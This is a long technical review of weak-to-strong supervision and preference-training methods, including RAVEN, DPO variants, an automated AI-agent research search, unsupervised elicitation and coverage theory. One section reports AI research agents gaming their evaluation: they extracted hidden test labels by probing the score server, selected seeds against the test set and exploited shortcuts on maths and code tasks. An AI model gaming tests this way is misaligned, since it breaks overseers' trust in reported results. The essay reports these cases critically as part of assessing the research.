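In their theoretical explanation, Jeon and colleagues assume that the ensemble usually gives the same answers as its best member. The student first learns to imitate the ensemble, so it ends up closest to the best supervisor. The assumption is reasonable when the supervisors make different mistakes, since averaging cancels many of them, but it can fail when several make the same mistake.

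Suppose supervisor A labels 80 of 100 preference pairs correctly, while supervisors B and C always pick the longer response, which is right in 60 pairs. All three might agree on 60 pairs, with 50 of those labels correct. These 60 pairs are the easy examples, and the longer response is labelled better in all of them because B and C always choose it. A student that learns to prefer length therefore fits all 60 labels, while one that judges quality perfectly fits only 50. The warm-up has removed every pair on which A disagreed with the length rule. If the student learns that rule, it will agree with B and C, and the weights will move away from A, the best supervisor.

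In the image experiments, RAVEN usually gave the best supervisor the highest weight. It did so in every run on the satellite images but failed to in some runs on the other two datasets. The supervisors' accuracies had a standard deviation of 8.4 points in the runs where it failed and 5.2 points in the others, so it tended to fail when the choice of supervisor mattered more. This is possibly because the supervisors' average is less like the best supervisor when that supervisor is far better than the rest. Even with these failures, RAVEN averaged slightly more than the 51.7% from training on the best supervisor alone, which would require trusted labels to identify that supervisor.

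### A version for DPO

In preference training, the supervisors are reward models and the student is a policy. Ordinary DPO uses the supervisor only to decide which response is preferred, so changing the supervisors' weights slightly would usually leave its loss unchanged. Jeon and colleagues therefore wrote a new loss, DPO-R. It first combines the reward models' scores for each response y:

R(y) = θ₁r₁(y) + θ₂r₂(y) + θ₃r₃(y)

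The preferred response c is the one with the higher combined score, and the other response is d. DPO-R then replaces DPO's single β with two numbers that depend on how far apart the scores are:

β_c = σ(R(c) − R(d)) and β_d = 1 − β_c

The loss on the pair is

−log σ( β_c log(π(c)/ref(c)) − β_d log(π(d)/ref(d)) )

If c scores 1.1 points higher than d, β_c is 0.75 and β_d is 0.25, so raising the log-probability of c counts three times as much as lowering that of d by the same amount. If the scores are equal, β_c and β_d are both 0.5 and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss with β = 0.5.

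The weights now affect the loss, but the earlier argument for why they find the best supervisor no longer applies. Call the two log-ratios u (for c) and v (for d). The expression inside σ equals β_c(u + v) − v, so a higher β_c lowers the loss only if u + v is positive. Suppose u is 0.5 and v is −3, meaning the policy has made c somewhat likelier and d much less likely, in agreement with the label. The loss is 0.16 if β_c is 0.5 and 0.28 if β_c is 0.75, so this pair would push the weights towards reward models that are less confident that c is better. The paper's theoretical explanation covers only cross-entropy, and its plots of the weights cover only images. It is therefore unclear whether RAVEN also finds the best supervisor in preference training.

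### Win rates under labelling shift

The main preference experiment used data from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The supervisors were Qwen models with half a billion parameters, which learned from helpfulness comparisons before labelling pairs from the harmlessness data. Qwen students with seven billion parameters trained on those labels with DPO or DPO-R. For comparison, Jeon and colleagues ran a version without distribution shift, in which the supervisors had learned from harmlessness data.

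In a second experiment with a distribution shift, the supervisors learned from comparisons of summaries, then labelled pairs from a dataset meant to make chat responses sound more human.

The table shows win rates, with PGR in brackets. A win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged a model's response more harmless, or more human-like, than the other response. "Bayesian" is an earlier ensemble method that ranks responses by the probabilities several weak models give them.

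| | Helpfulness to harmlessness | Summaries to human-like chat | Harmlessness, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 59.82 | 57.50 | 59.82 |
| Plain training | 61.38 (21.8%) | 67.86 (40.6%) | 61.49 (23.3%) |
| Equal-weight ensemble | 62.73 (40.6%) | 68.09 (41.5%) | 61.43 (22.5%) |
| Bayesian | 61.41 (22.2%) | 68.18 (41.9%) | 62.83 (42.0%) |
| RAVEN | 64.04 (58.9%) | 70.37 (50.5%) | 63.60 (52.8%) |
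| Strong ceiling | 66.98 | 83.00 | 66.98 |

RAVEN had the highest win rate of the weakly supervised methods in all three experiments. The paper reports a 33% improvement on preferences under shift. This is the average of two relative increases in PGR over the best alternative, 45% in one experiment and 21% in the other. Win rate improved by 1.3 and 2.2 percentage points in these two experiments.

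These differences are small. The harmlessness test had only 1,000 examples, so the 1.3-point improvement could be due to chance. The paper gives standard deviations for its main image and Amazon-review results but not for its preference results.

Plain training had nearly the same PGR with and without the shift, so the collapse seen on images does not appear here. The researchers could not make a similar check for human-like chat because they did not train supervisors on that dataset.

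### Two scores that should not match

The harmlessness comparison varies the amount of student training data as well as the supervisor's training data. The shifted students had three times as many training examples as the unshifted ones, and Jeon and colleagues say this improved the shifted students' results. The extra data may have roughly offset the worse labels. A fair test would give both groups of students the same number of examples.

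The identical baselines are harder to explain. One set of supervisors learned from helpfulness data and the other from harmlessness data, yet both have a win rate of 59.82%. Both ceilings are 66.98%, although one should have had three times as much training data. The paper doesn't explain either match. It seems most likely that the researchers measured each baseline once and used it for both experiments.

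It is also unclear what the supervisor's win rate measures, because a reward model doesn't write responses. One appendix describes the weak models as reward models, while another describes them as trained with DPO. The win rate may come from a small policy trained separately. If so, PGR does not measure how far the student surpassed the model that labelled its data.

PGR is sensitive to the supervisor's measured win rate, which is its baseline. If the helpfulness-trained supervisor's true win rate were 55%, the shifted student's PGR would be 53% instead of 22%. If the harmlessness-trained supervisor's were 61%, the unshifted student's PGR would be about 8% instead of 23%. The students' own win rates, 61.38% and 61.49%, don't depend on that baseline, so they are better evidence that there was no collapse.

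Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other quality. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, report examples from small models trained on the same data. Their helpfulness-trained models preferred the better response in only 0.2% of pairs where that response refused a dangerous request, and in 18.7% of pairs where it refused an offensive one.

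A supervisor that prefers compliance to refusal would consistently mislabel such pairs, and DPO on those labels should make a policy more harmful. The harmlessness training pairs may be less clear-cut than these tests, since many probably don't contrast a refusal with a dangerous answer. But if the labels were mostly wrong, the students' results need another explanation. The paper doesn't report the supervisors' accuracy on the harmlessness pairs, which would help show whether the labels were mostly wrong.

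### Random seeds as stand-ins for people

RAVEN's supervisors are supposed to represent annotators with different backgrounds. In the main experiments, they shared an architecture and training data and differed mainly in their random seeds. Jeon and colleagues say it is unclear whether these differences capture the diversity of human annotators.

Different seeds did produce useful variety on images. The supervisors' accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.6 points on the wildlife photographs, compared with 0.8 on ordinary ImageNet. On the Amazon reviews, the standard deviation was at most 0.06 points, so the supervisors were almost equally accurate. RAVEN's large improvement there probably came from something other than identifying the best supervisor, perhaps the warm-up.

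In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence about reward models. They pretrained five versions of the same language model with different seeds, then fine-tuned each five times on preference data to produce 25 reward models. On familiar data, the reward models' accuracies had a standard deviation of less than one point. The reward models disagreed more on responses that were selected for high scores or written by policies trained to score highly, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Sampled summaries selected by a single reward model beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time. An ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and one that varied the pretraining seed raised it to 90%.

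RAVEN's preference supervisors all started from the same pretrained Qwen model, so they resemble the less diverse of the two ensembles. Even the more diverse ensemble kept the errors its members shared, such as overrating answers formatted as lists.

People also disagree for reasons that training with different random seeds does not reproduce. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators' preferences clearly diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements, differing tastes in length were a factor in 38% and 44%, while errors in the responses were a factor in only 14% and 24%. Many prompts were also ambiguous, and each response answered a reasonable interpretation.

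With annotators like these, there may be no single best supervisor. If two people like brief answers and a third likes detailed ones, RAVEN may give the third person little weight, even though that person has made no mistake. Its warm-up would also leave out every pair where their tastes conflict.

Jeon and colleagues tried two ways of making the supervisors more diverse, though only on images. In one experiment they used three different architectures, and in the other they trained each supervisor on data from a different place or period, such as a different hospital. RAVEN still had the highest average PGR in both, but it was only about 10%, compared with 16% when the supervisors differed mainly by seed.

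A supervisor's expertise also varies by subject. A pharmacist may judge answers about drug interactions well and answers about dogs badly, but RAVEN gives each supervisor one weight for the whole dataset. The researchers tried separate weights for each example, which could in principle account for these differences, but average accuracy on images fell from 52.0% to 50.1%. They think the larger number of weights was harder to train.

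## Anthropic's automated search for weak-to-strong methods

People designed all the methods described so far. In April 2026, Anthropic released *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how nine AI agents proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. On a chat-preference task, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, while two of the paper's authors had reached 0.23. OpenAI's 2023 student models had recovered only about a tenth of the gap on chat preferences, so a method that reliably recovered nearly all of it would be a major advance. However, the evidence that the agents found such a method is much weaker than the 0.97 score makes it seem.

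### The task and its single score

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer base model with eight times as many parameters. They learned from separate sets of pairs in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test combined new pairs from these datasets with pairs from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which supplied no training data. The experiment therefore involved deployment shift but no labelling shift.

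Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. The first trained the student on all the weak labels, and the second on only the high-confidence ones. The third replaced the weak labels with the student's own judgements, and the fourth taught the student to write critiques that would help the supervisor judge. The best result was 0.23.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, and worked for another five days, or 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They had the authors' code for the earlier methods, a shared forum and a server that returned the PGR of any predictions they submitted. Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the work, reports that without these suggestions the agents quickly settled on similar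 ideas and reached a PGR of almost three times 0.23. The comparison with people is uneven because the two authors tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the authors' code.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report one PGR for the whole test, without separate figures for familiar and shifted pairs, so a large difference between the two could go unnoticed. The ceiling model was trained on trusted HelpSteer labels, so it may also lose accuracy on shifted pairs, as Le and colleagues' models did. A weakly supervised student might then beat the ceiling on shifted pairs while falling well short of it on familiar ones. In the invented example below, the two kinds of test pair are equally common.

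| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs | 60% | 69% | 74% | 0.64 |
| Shifted pairs | 58% | 70.4% | 66% | 1.55 |
| All pairs | 59% | 69.7% | 70% | 0.97 |

The real results may have been much more even than this. But the combined figure doesn't show how well the student handled deployment shift.

### Correcting labels with the student's own opinion

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence that may be wrong. Before training, it has the student choose between the two responses, using several prompt templates and both response orders. The difference between the log-probabilities of answering "A" and "B" is the student's margin. The average margin gives a prior, p, the student's initial probability that A is better.

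The method also estimates how reliable each weak label is. Call this r, the chance that the supervisor picks the better response on a pair of this kind. (The full method allows different error rates for the supervisor's two possible verdicts.) If the supervisor picks A, Bayes' rule gives the probability that A really is better, known as the posterior:

r × p / (r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p))

Suppose the label is 70% reliable and the student's prior is 80% for B, so p is 0.2. The posterior is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 0.37. The label flips from A to B. Other combinations give different results:

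| Student's prior | Reliability of the label "A" | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for B | 70% | 0.37 |
| 80% for B | 90% | 0.69 |
| 55% for B | 70% | 0.66 |
| 50% for each | 70% | 0.70 |
| 80% for A | 70% | 0.90 |

A label flips only if the student's confidence in the other response exceeds the label's reliability. With a flat prior, the posterior equals the label's reliability, so no label flips.

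The student then trains on the posteriors as soft labels. Its new predictions help re-estimate the reliabilities and the posteriors, and the cycle runs twice. This is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard technique for estimating a hidden quantity, here the true preference, together with the error rates of the evidence about it.

The method estimates the supervisor's reliability without trusted labels by choosing the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable, given the student's prior. This works only if the prior is informative. If the student is confidently wrong about some kind of pair, the method may attribute the disagreement to supervisor error and change labels that were right. Bayes' rule in this form also assumes that the supervisor and the student make their mistakes independently. If both favour long answers, their agreement makes a wrong label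 look more trustworthy, as the last row of the table shows.

### The production trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried the EM method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness in chat. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within noise.

They attribute this to the prior. The base model's margins on the production comparisons were too small to correct many labels. In the example, a prior of 80% for B corresponds to a margin of about 1.4 in natural logarithms, while a prior of 55% corresponds to 0.2. With the smaller margin, the posterior for A is 0.66 instead of 0.70. The student would train on almost the same labels as before, so the result should be almost the same.

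The researchers suspect that the margins understated how well Sonnet 4 could compare responses. They measured the margins by having the base model answer with a single token, A or B, and did not try letting it reason first. Production comparisons may also be harder to judge than public ones, because responses from a well-trained assistant can be very close in quality. In that case, better prompting might not be enough.

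According to the researchers' own account, the method Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4 was EM, which had a PGR of 0.78, and not the highest-scoring method, which had a PGR of 0.97. Anthropic nevertheless describes the method it tried as the agents' "most effective", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed in production. The null result is good evidence that label correction needs an informative prior, but it provides little evidence about whether the highest-scoring method would work at that scale.

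### Rewarding consistent answers

One method, with a PGR of 0.93, uses the idea that a good judge prefers the same response whichever comes first. It begins with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a 2022 technique for finding a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels. A linear probe is applied to the student's hidden states for the same pair of responses in both orders. If the probe gives the first response a 90% chance of being better in one order, it should give the response that now comes first a 10% chance after the swap. CCS trains the probe to be consistent in this way and confident.

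The full method has several steps:

1. Train a probe on each layer of the student and keep the one with the lowest loss.
2. Decide which end of the probe's scale means "better". CCS cannot determine this, so the method picks the direction that agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. Resample the training data, favouring pairs on which the probe and the supervisor agree and almost dropping those on which they disagree.
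4. Fine-tune the student on the resampled data for one pass, using the supervisor's soft labels.
5. Make small random changes to the student's added weights, and move towards the changes that make its answers more consistent and confident on unlabelled pairs.
6. Repeat everything with 16 random seeds and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

In step 5, the score for each pair is

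(1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) × |2p₁ − 1|

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first response is better, before and after the swap. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.8. If both are 0.9, because the student simply prefers whatever comes first, the score is 0.16. Training therefore discourages a bias towards position.

The method does not correct a bias towards length, because any rule that ignores the order of the responses can be perfectly consistent. A student that always prefers the longer response also gives 0.9 and 0.1, and gets the full 0.8. The method relies on the supervisor's labels and the student's pretraining to point the student towards quality before step 5, which strengthens whatever rule the student has found.

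The PGR of 0.93 also benefits from averaging 16 students. Wen, Qiu and colleagues do not mention averaging ceiling models in the same way, so the ceiling may be too low and the PGR too high, as with ANCHOR.

### Unlimited scores on the test set

The researchers removed all trusted labels from the agents' working environments but let the agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They say this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose among methods. The winning method's score is therefore too high on average, because the agents selected it partly for its luck on those pairs.

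A rough calculation suggests how much luck could matter. Suppose the test had 2,000 pairs and the supervisor and ceiling were 11 points apart, as in the invented example. The standard error of a student's accuracy would be about one point, or 0.09 in PGR. Among 500 equally good methods with independent errors, the best would typically score about three standard errors, or 0.28, above its true level. Subtracting 0.28 from 0.97 leaves 0.69, which is still three times the authors' 0.23. In practice, luck would matter less because every method is tested on the same pairs, so their errors would be correlated.

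The agents' attempts were not always independent. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, used the one that scored best on the test to train the next generation, and repeated the process, so luck could build up over generations. Agents also extracted test labels for the five pairs they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether PGR rose. This is a warning about how agents can exploit a test, but it explains little of the result, since five extra correct answers out of 2,000 would add only about 0.02 to PGR.

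Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task, and gives examples from mathematics and code. Disqualifying those entries doesn't remove the effect of repeated selection. The simplest check would be to score the winning method once on new preference pairs, but the researchers don't report doing this.

The search also used trusted labels, which are supposed to be unavailable in the weak-to-strong problem. Every PGR score depends on them, so the agents had trusted feedback on each method, even though their students trained on weak labels. OpenAI's early stopping also used trusted labels, but to a lesser extent. Developers without trusted labels for their real task would have to find a method on a task that has them and hope that it transfers. Results on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 can't show how well a method would transfer, because the agents were also optimising their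 methods against the pairs in both benchmarks.

The code and datasets are public, but no independent group seems to have published a replication by early October 2026. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner from the same group used a stricter procedure to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they kept the test examples and one entire benchmark hidden from the agents, and had a monitor check each method's code before training. The top method for each of ten faults beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, however, the improvement didn't generalise. They also acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 scored methods will look better than it is. The paper makes automated research more credible in general, but it doesn't test any weak-to-strong method.

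### Transfer to mathematics and code

The best evidence that the agents found something real comes from two other tasks, judging solutions to mathematics problems and to programming problems. The researchers applied two of the chat methods to these tasks, and could adjust the settings but not add or remove components. The method that had scored 0.97 on chat reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still double what the researchers' tuned methods had achieved. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but scored below zero on code.

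The method worked on mathematics, which would be unlikely if the 0.97 had come entirely from lucky seeds and extracted labels. The second method's failure on code has the same explanation as the Sonnet 4 result. The method relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

Mathematics and code are imperfect tests, though. When agents worked on these tasks directly, they found ways to do well without learning from the supervisor or using the student's knowledge. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. Others ran the programs, or grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Methods based on such patterns also did well on the shifted test data, so testing on that data did not reveal them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues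 do not include the 0.97 method among the five they describe in detail, so it is hard to judge from their account whether it benefits from similar patterns.

### Preference training with no supervisor

Several of the agents' methods rely so much on the student's own knowledge that they may not need a supervisor. Unsupervised elicitation tries to do without one. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe it as a special case of weak-to-strong generalisation that ignores the weak labels.

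Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. It maximises

α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model understands. Take four claims, that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that hacking software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. If the model sees "honesty is more harmless" marked true, it will expect "writing correct code is more harmless" to be true as well. The second part stops the search from marking a claim and its reverse both true.

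ICM starts with a few randomly labelled examples, usually eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label that is most probable under the model given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. ICM keeps the new labels if the total score rises. It may also keep them if the score falls, but this becomes less likely as the drop gets larger and the search goes on.

On Alpaca, a set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 68.0% after training on ICM's labels and 65.5% after training on human labels. The human training labels were somewhat noisy because they came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were majority votes of four people. The result therefore doesn't show that ICM beats trusted human supervision. CCS on its own scored only 53.0%, even with the best layer chosen using the test labels,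 which raises some doubt about how much the probe contributes to the agents' 0.93 method. Probes may work better on other models and datasets.

The researchers also trained reward models on 5,000 pairs of the kind Anthropic uses in production. With Claude Sonnet 4, a version of ICM adapted to long texts averaged 79% on RewardBench, a public reward-model test. This was better than training on 512 human labels but worse than training on 5,000. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than training on 5,000 human labels. On two of the hardest parts of the test, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet 4 model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

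The researchers then trained policies, which most weak-to-strong experiments don't do. They trained one version of Sonnet 4 by reinforcement learning with the ICM reward model and another with the human-supervised one. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Its reward model had been less accurate overall, so pairwise accuracy was again a limited guide to the finished policy. However, the scores came from a third reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, which might share biases with the reward models used in training. The scores also can't show whether people would find the assistants equally good.

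The first version of the paper, which Wen and colleagues released in June 2025, made the stronger claim that both the reward model and an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed their human-supervised counterparts. The revised results suggest that good human labels become more valuable when a stronger model can learn more from them, at least when there are thousands of labels.

### How much the weak labels contribute

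ICM's success may not depend on its elaborate search. In a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried much simpler ways of drawing out the same knowledge, including putting a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This recovered 53 to 93% of the performance gap between the model without examples and the same model with many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of using correct labels. The examples evidently helped the model recognise the task, regardless of their labels.

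Adding two of ICM's components, consistency and reusing the model's own predictions as examples, raised recovery to between 83 and 100%. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples.

On some familiar datasets, a student can get close to its ceiling with no useful feedback. A high PGR there may reflect what the student already knew rather than what it learned from its supervisor. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why a student can do well without useful feedback. It treats the pretrained model as a prior over possible sets of answers, and favouring coherent answers keeps the model from fitting noise. On this account, the method as a whole is semi-supervised, since the knowledge in the prior came from pretraining.

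The agents' chat task seems to need more than this. One of the four methods the authors tuned used the student's own judgements as labels, and it scored no higher than 0.23. The agents' methods vary widely in how much they use the weak labels. The EM method weighs every label against the student's prior. The 0.93 method uses them to orient the probe, choose the training pairs and start the fine-tuning, but not in the final search for consistency. Another method, which reached 0.68, takes all its labels from the weak supervisor. It trains for two passes on the half of the data where the supervisor is most confident, then for three passes on all of it at half the learning rate.

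That last result could mean that weak labels carry far more useful information than plain training extracts from them. But the authors had also tuned a method that trains on confident weak labels, and its PGR was at most 0.23. One extra phase of training is unlikely to account for the whole difference, and some of it may come from the agents' much longer search against the test. To separate the contributions, someone would need to rerun each method with random labels in place of the supervisor's. If PGR barely fell, the gain would come from elicitation. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report no such control.

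Labels matter more when the student has something new to learn. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by around ten percentage points. The unsupervised methods gained less, and some fell to near chance. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a clearer case, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance because the model could not have learned this preference from pretraining. A weak supervisor who knew the rule but sometimes misapplied it would have been much more useful.

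The risk is greater when pretraining makes the wrong feature more salient to the model than the intended one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, prompting methods and probes trained on easy labelled examples. One dataset contained political statements that the model could sort by factual accuracy or by political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning, even when the model was prompted about accuracy, because leaning was more salient to it. Averaging several predictors, or combining unsupervised probes with easy labelled examples, helped only partly.

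Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with political value statements, to test whether the methods would be confident about the solutions and unsure about the statements. No method did this reliably. A similar failure in preference training would be a serious problem for the EM method, which corrects a supervisor's labels most strongly where the student is most confident. If the student were confident on questions of taste, the method would correct those labels too, even though the student's judgement there is no better than the supervisor's.

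## Preference data coverage and the policies trained on it

Correcting a supervisor's labels improves what a student learns about the labelled responses, but training can push a policy to generate responses that appear in no preference pair. The resulting harm depends on coverage, meaning how well the labelled data represent the responses the policy will generate. Theorists have quantified coverage, which helps explain why two training methods can produce very different policies from the same pairs.

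### Three responses and one comparison

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the labelled data compare only A with B. The judge preferred A in every pair. Policies P and Q were both trained on these labels.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss (β = 1) | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Policy P | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
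| Policy Q | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 1.78 |

Policies P and Q have the same DPO loss because both make answer A four times as likely as answer B, and the loss depends only on that ratio. But Q writes answer C 90% of the time, even though nobody has judged C and it could be the best answer or a dangerous one.

The KL penalty behind DPO doesn't rule out Q, because Q is the best KL-penalised policy for a reward that scores C about 3.9 points above A. Comparisons of A with B provide no evidence against such a reward.

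In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to the responses that the policy writes during training, so the penalty is 1.78β for Q and only 0.17β for P. With β at 1, training will still end at Q if the reward model happens to score C 3.9 points above A. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.39 is enough. The penalty therefore protects against unjudged responses only if the reward model doesn't overrate them by much.

### The coverage coefficient

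Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a standard measure from reinforcement learning. For a policy π and data distribution μ, the coverage coefficient is the largest value, over all prompts x and responses y, of

π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

If the labelled responses came from the reference policy, P's coefficient would be 1.6 (from response A) and Q's would be 9 (from C). But in the example, C never appears in the labelled data, so the coefficient is infinite for any policy that ever produces C.

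The ratio matters because developers can measure a reward model's error only on the data they have. If a response is nine times as common in a policy's output as in the data, an error on that response counts nine times as much in the average over the policy's output. The reward model's average error on a policy's responses is therefore at most the policy's coefficient times the model's average error on the data.

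Song and colleagues compare two conditions, assuming that the data come from the reference policy. Global coverage requires a single modest limit on the coefficient of every possible policy. In the example that limit is 10, because a policy could write C every time. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL distance of the reference. Within a distance of 0.2, no policy can write C more than about 33% of the time, so a limit of 3.3 is enough.

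Global coverage is implausible for real text. A particular 200-word answer may have an extremely small probability under the reference policy, so a policy that always wrote that answer would have an extremely large coverage coefficient. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a fixed dataset is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the most capable models.

### What DPO and online training each need

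Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage for any guarantee, while online RLHF needs only local coverage. "Online" here means the policy generates responses during training, although the reward model learned from a fixed set of pairs.

They assume that DPO's implied reward is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses, and show that the trained policy can still fail. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and that the best policy would write A 80% of the time and B 20%. Now let the implied reward be 0.1 too low for both A and B, which is a mean squared error of only 0.01. With β at 1, the trained policy writes A and B 0.90 times as often as the best policy would, which leaves 10% for C. With β at 0.1, the factor is 0.37, and C gets 63%.

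The reference gives C zero probability, so the policy's KL distance from the reference is infinite, which makes its penalty in the RLHF objective infinite too. The theorem's conclusion that DPO's performance may be infinitely bad comes from this penalty. The theorem doesn't show that C is a bad response, or that ordinary training would produce this policy. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice such KL distances are large but finite.

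When global coverage does hold, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times

(global coefficient) × √(mean squared error of the implied reward)

The bound for RLHF has the same form but uses the smaller local coefficient. It requires the reward model's scores to lie between −R and R, which developers can ensure by clipping them. The policy's KL distance is then at most 2R/β.

That distance can still be very large. It is 100 when R is 5 and β is 0.1, and policies that far away may have enormous coefficients. The result therefore shows that RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's and is sometimes much better, but not that the guarantee is useful for a real language model. Experiments also suggest an advantage for RLHF, since the implicit reward of a DPO policy lost more accuracy on new responses than an ordinary reward model did.

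### Useful extrapolation

Shifting probability towards unlabelled responses can also be what developers want. DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, so other responses must become more likely. Song and colleagues show when the probability shifts to better responses.

Describe each response by two features, and let A have features (1, 0), B (½, ½) and C (0, 1). The true reward is 1 point per unit of the first feature and 10 per unit of the second, so A is worth 1, B 5.5 and C 10. Comparisons of A with B show that moving half a unit from the first feature to the second is worth 4.5 points. A model that scores responses by these features will infer that C is another 4.5 points better than B, and it will be right. (The paper prints the two reward weights the other way round, which would make C the worst response, but the argument needs them in this order.)

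In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, the researchers gave DPO and an online method 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses. Both methods raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. The researchers then removed the shared features, so that comparing some responses gave no information about others. DPO still moved probability to unseen responses but had no basis for choosing the good ones.

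Coverage therefore depends on a model's features as well as on which texts appear in the data, much as coverage expansion in classification theory depends on unlabelled inputs having labelled neighbours. Extrapolating from the data can also spread a weak supervisor's errors. If the supervisor always prefers the longer of two short answers, the student may rate a very long answer higher still.

### Adding an online penalty to DPO

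Song and colleagues' own method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), combines DPO's loss on labelled pairs with a KL penalty on responses that the policy writes during training:

DPO loss + λ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The new responses don't need labels or a reward model. In the three-response example, this penalty would distinguish P from Q. Among the policies that make A four times as likely as B, the one closest to the reference writes C about 12% of the time.

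The researchers tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models and GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 |
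| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 |

HyPO clearly reduced the KL distance. Its improvement in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where it is under two standard deviations.

They also trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, its length-corrected win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

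HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than earlier work reported for ordinary RLHF. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain every benefit of online training, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

KL distance can stay small while coverage becomes very poor. Suppose the reference policy generates one response once in a million times, and a new policy generates it 10% of the time, leaving the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. The coverage coefficient is 100,000, but the KL distance is about 1.06, less than Q's. KL is small here because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the logarithm of 100,000 is only 11.5.

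Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the logarithm with the ratio itself. Their measure of coverage, here called κ, is the average of

π(y | x) / ref(y | x)

over the responses that π writes. The policy that favours the one-in-a-million response has a κ of about 10,000. The chi-squared divergence is (κ − 1)/2, so penalising it penalises poor coverage directly.

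Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one part of DPO. Where DPO takes the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y)/ref(y), χPO uses

φ(z) = z + log z

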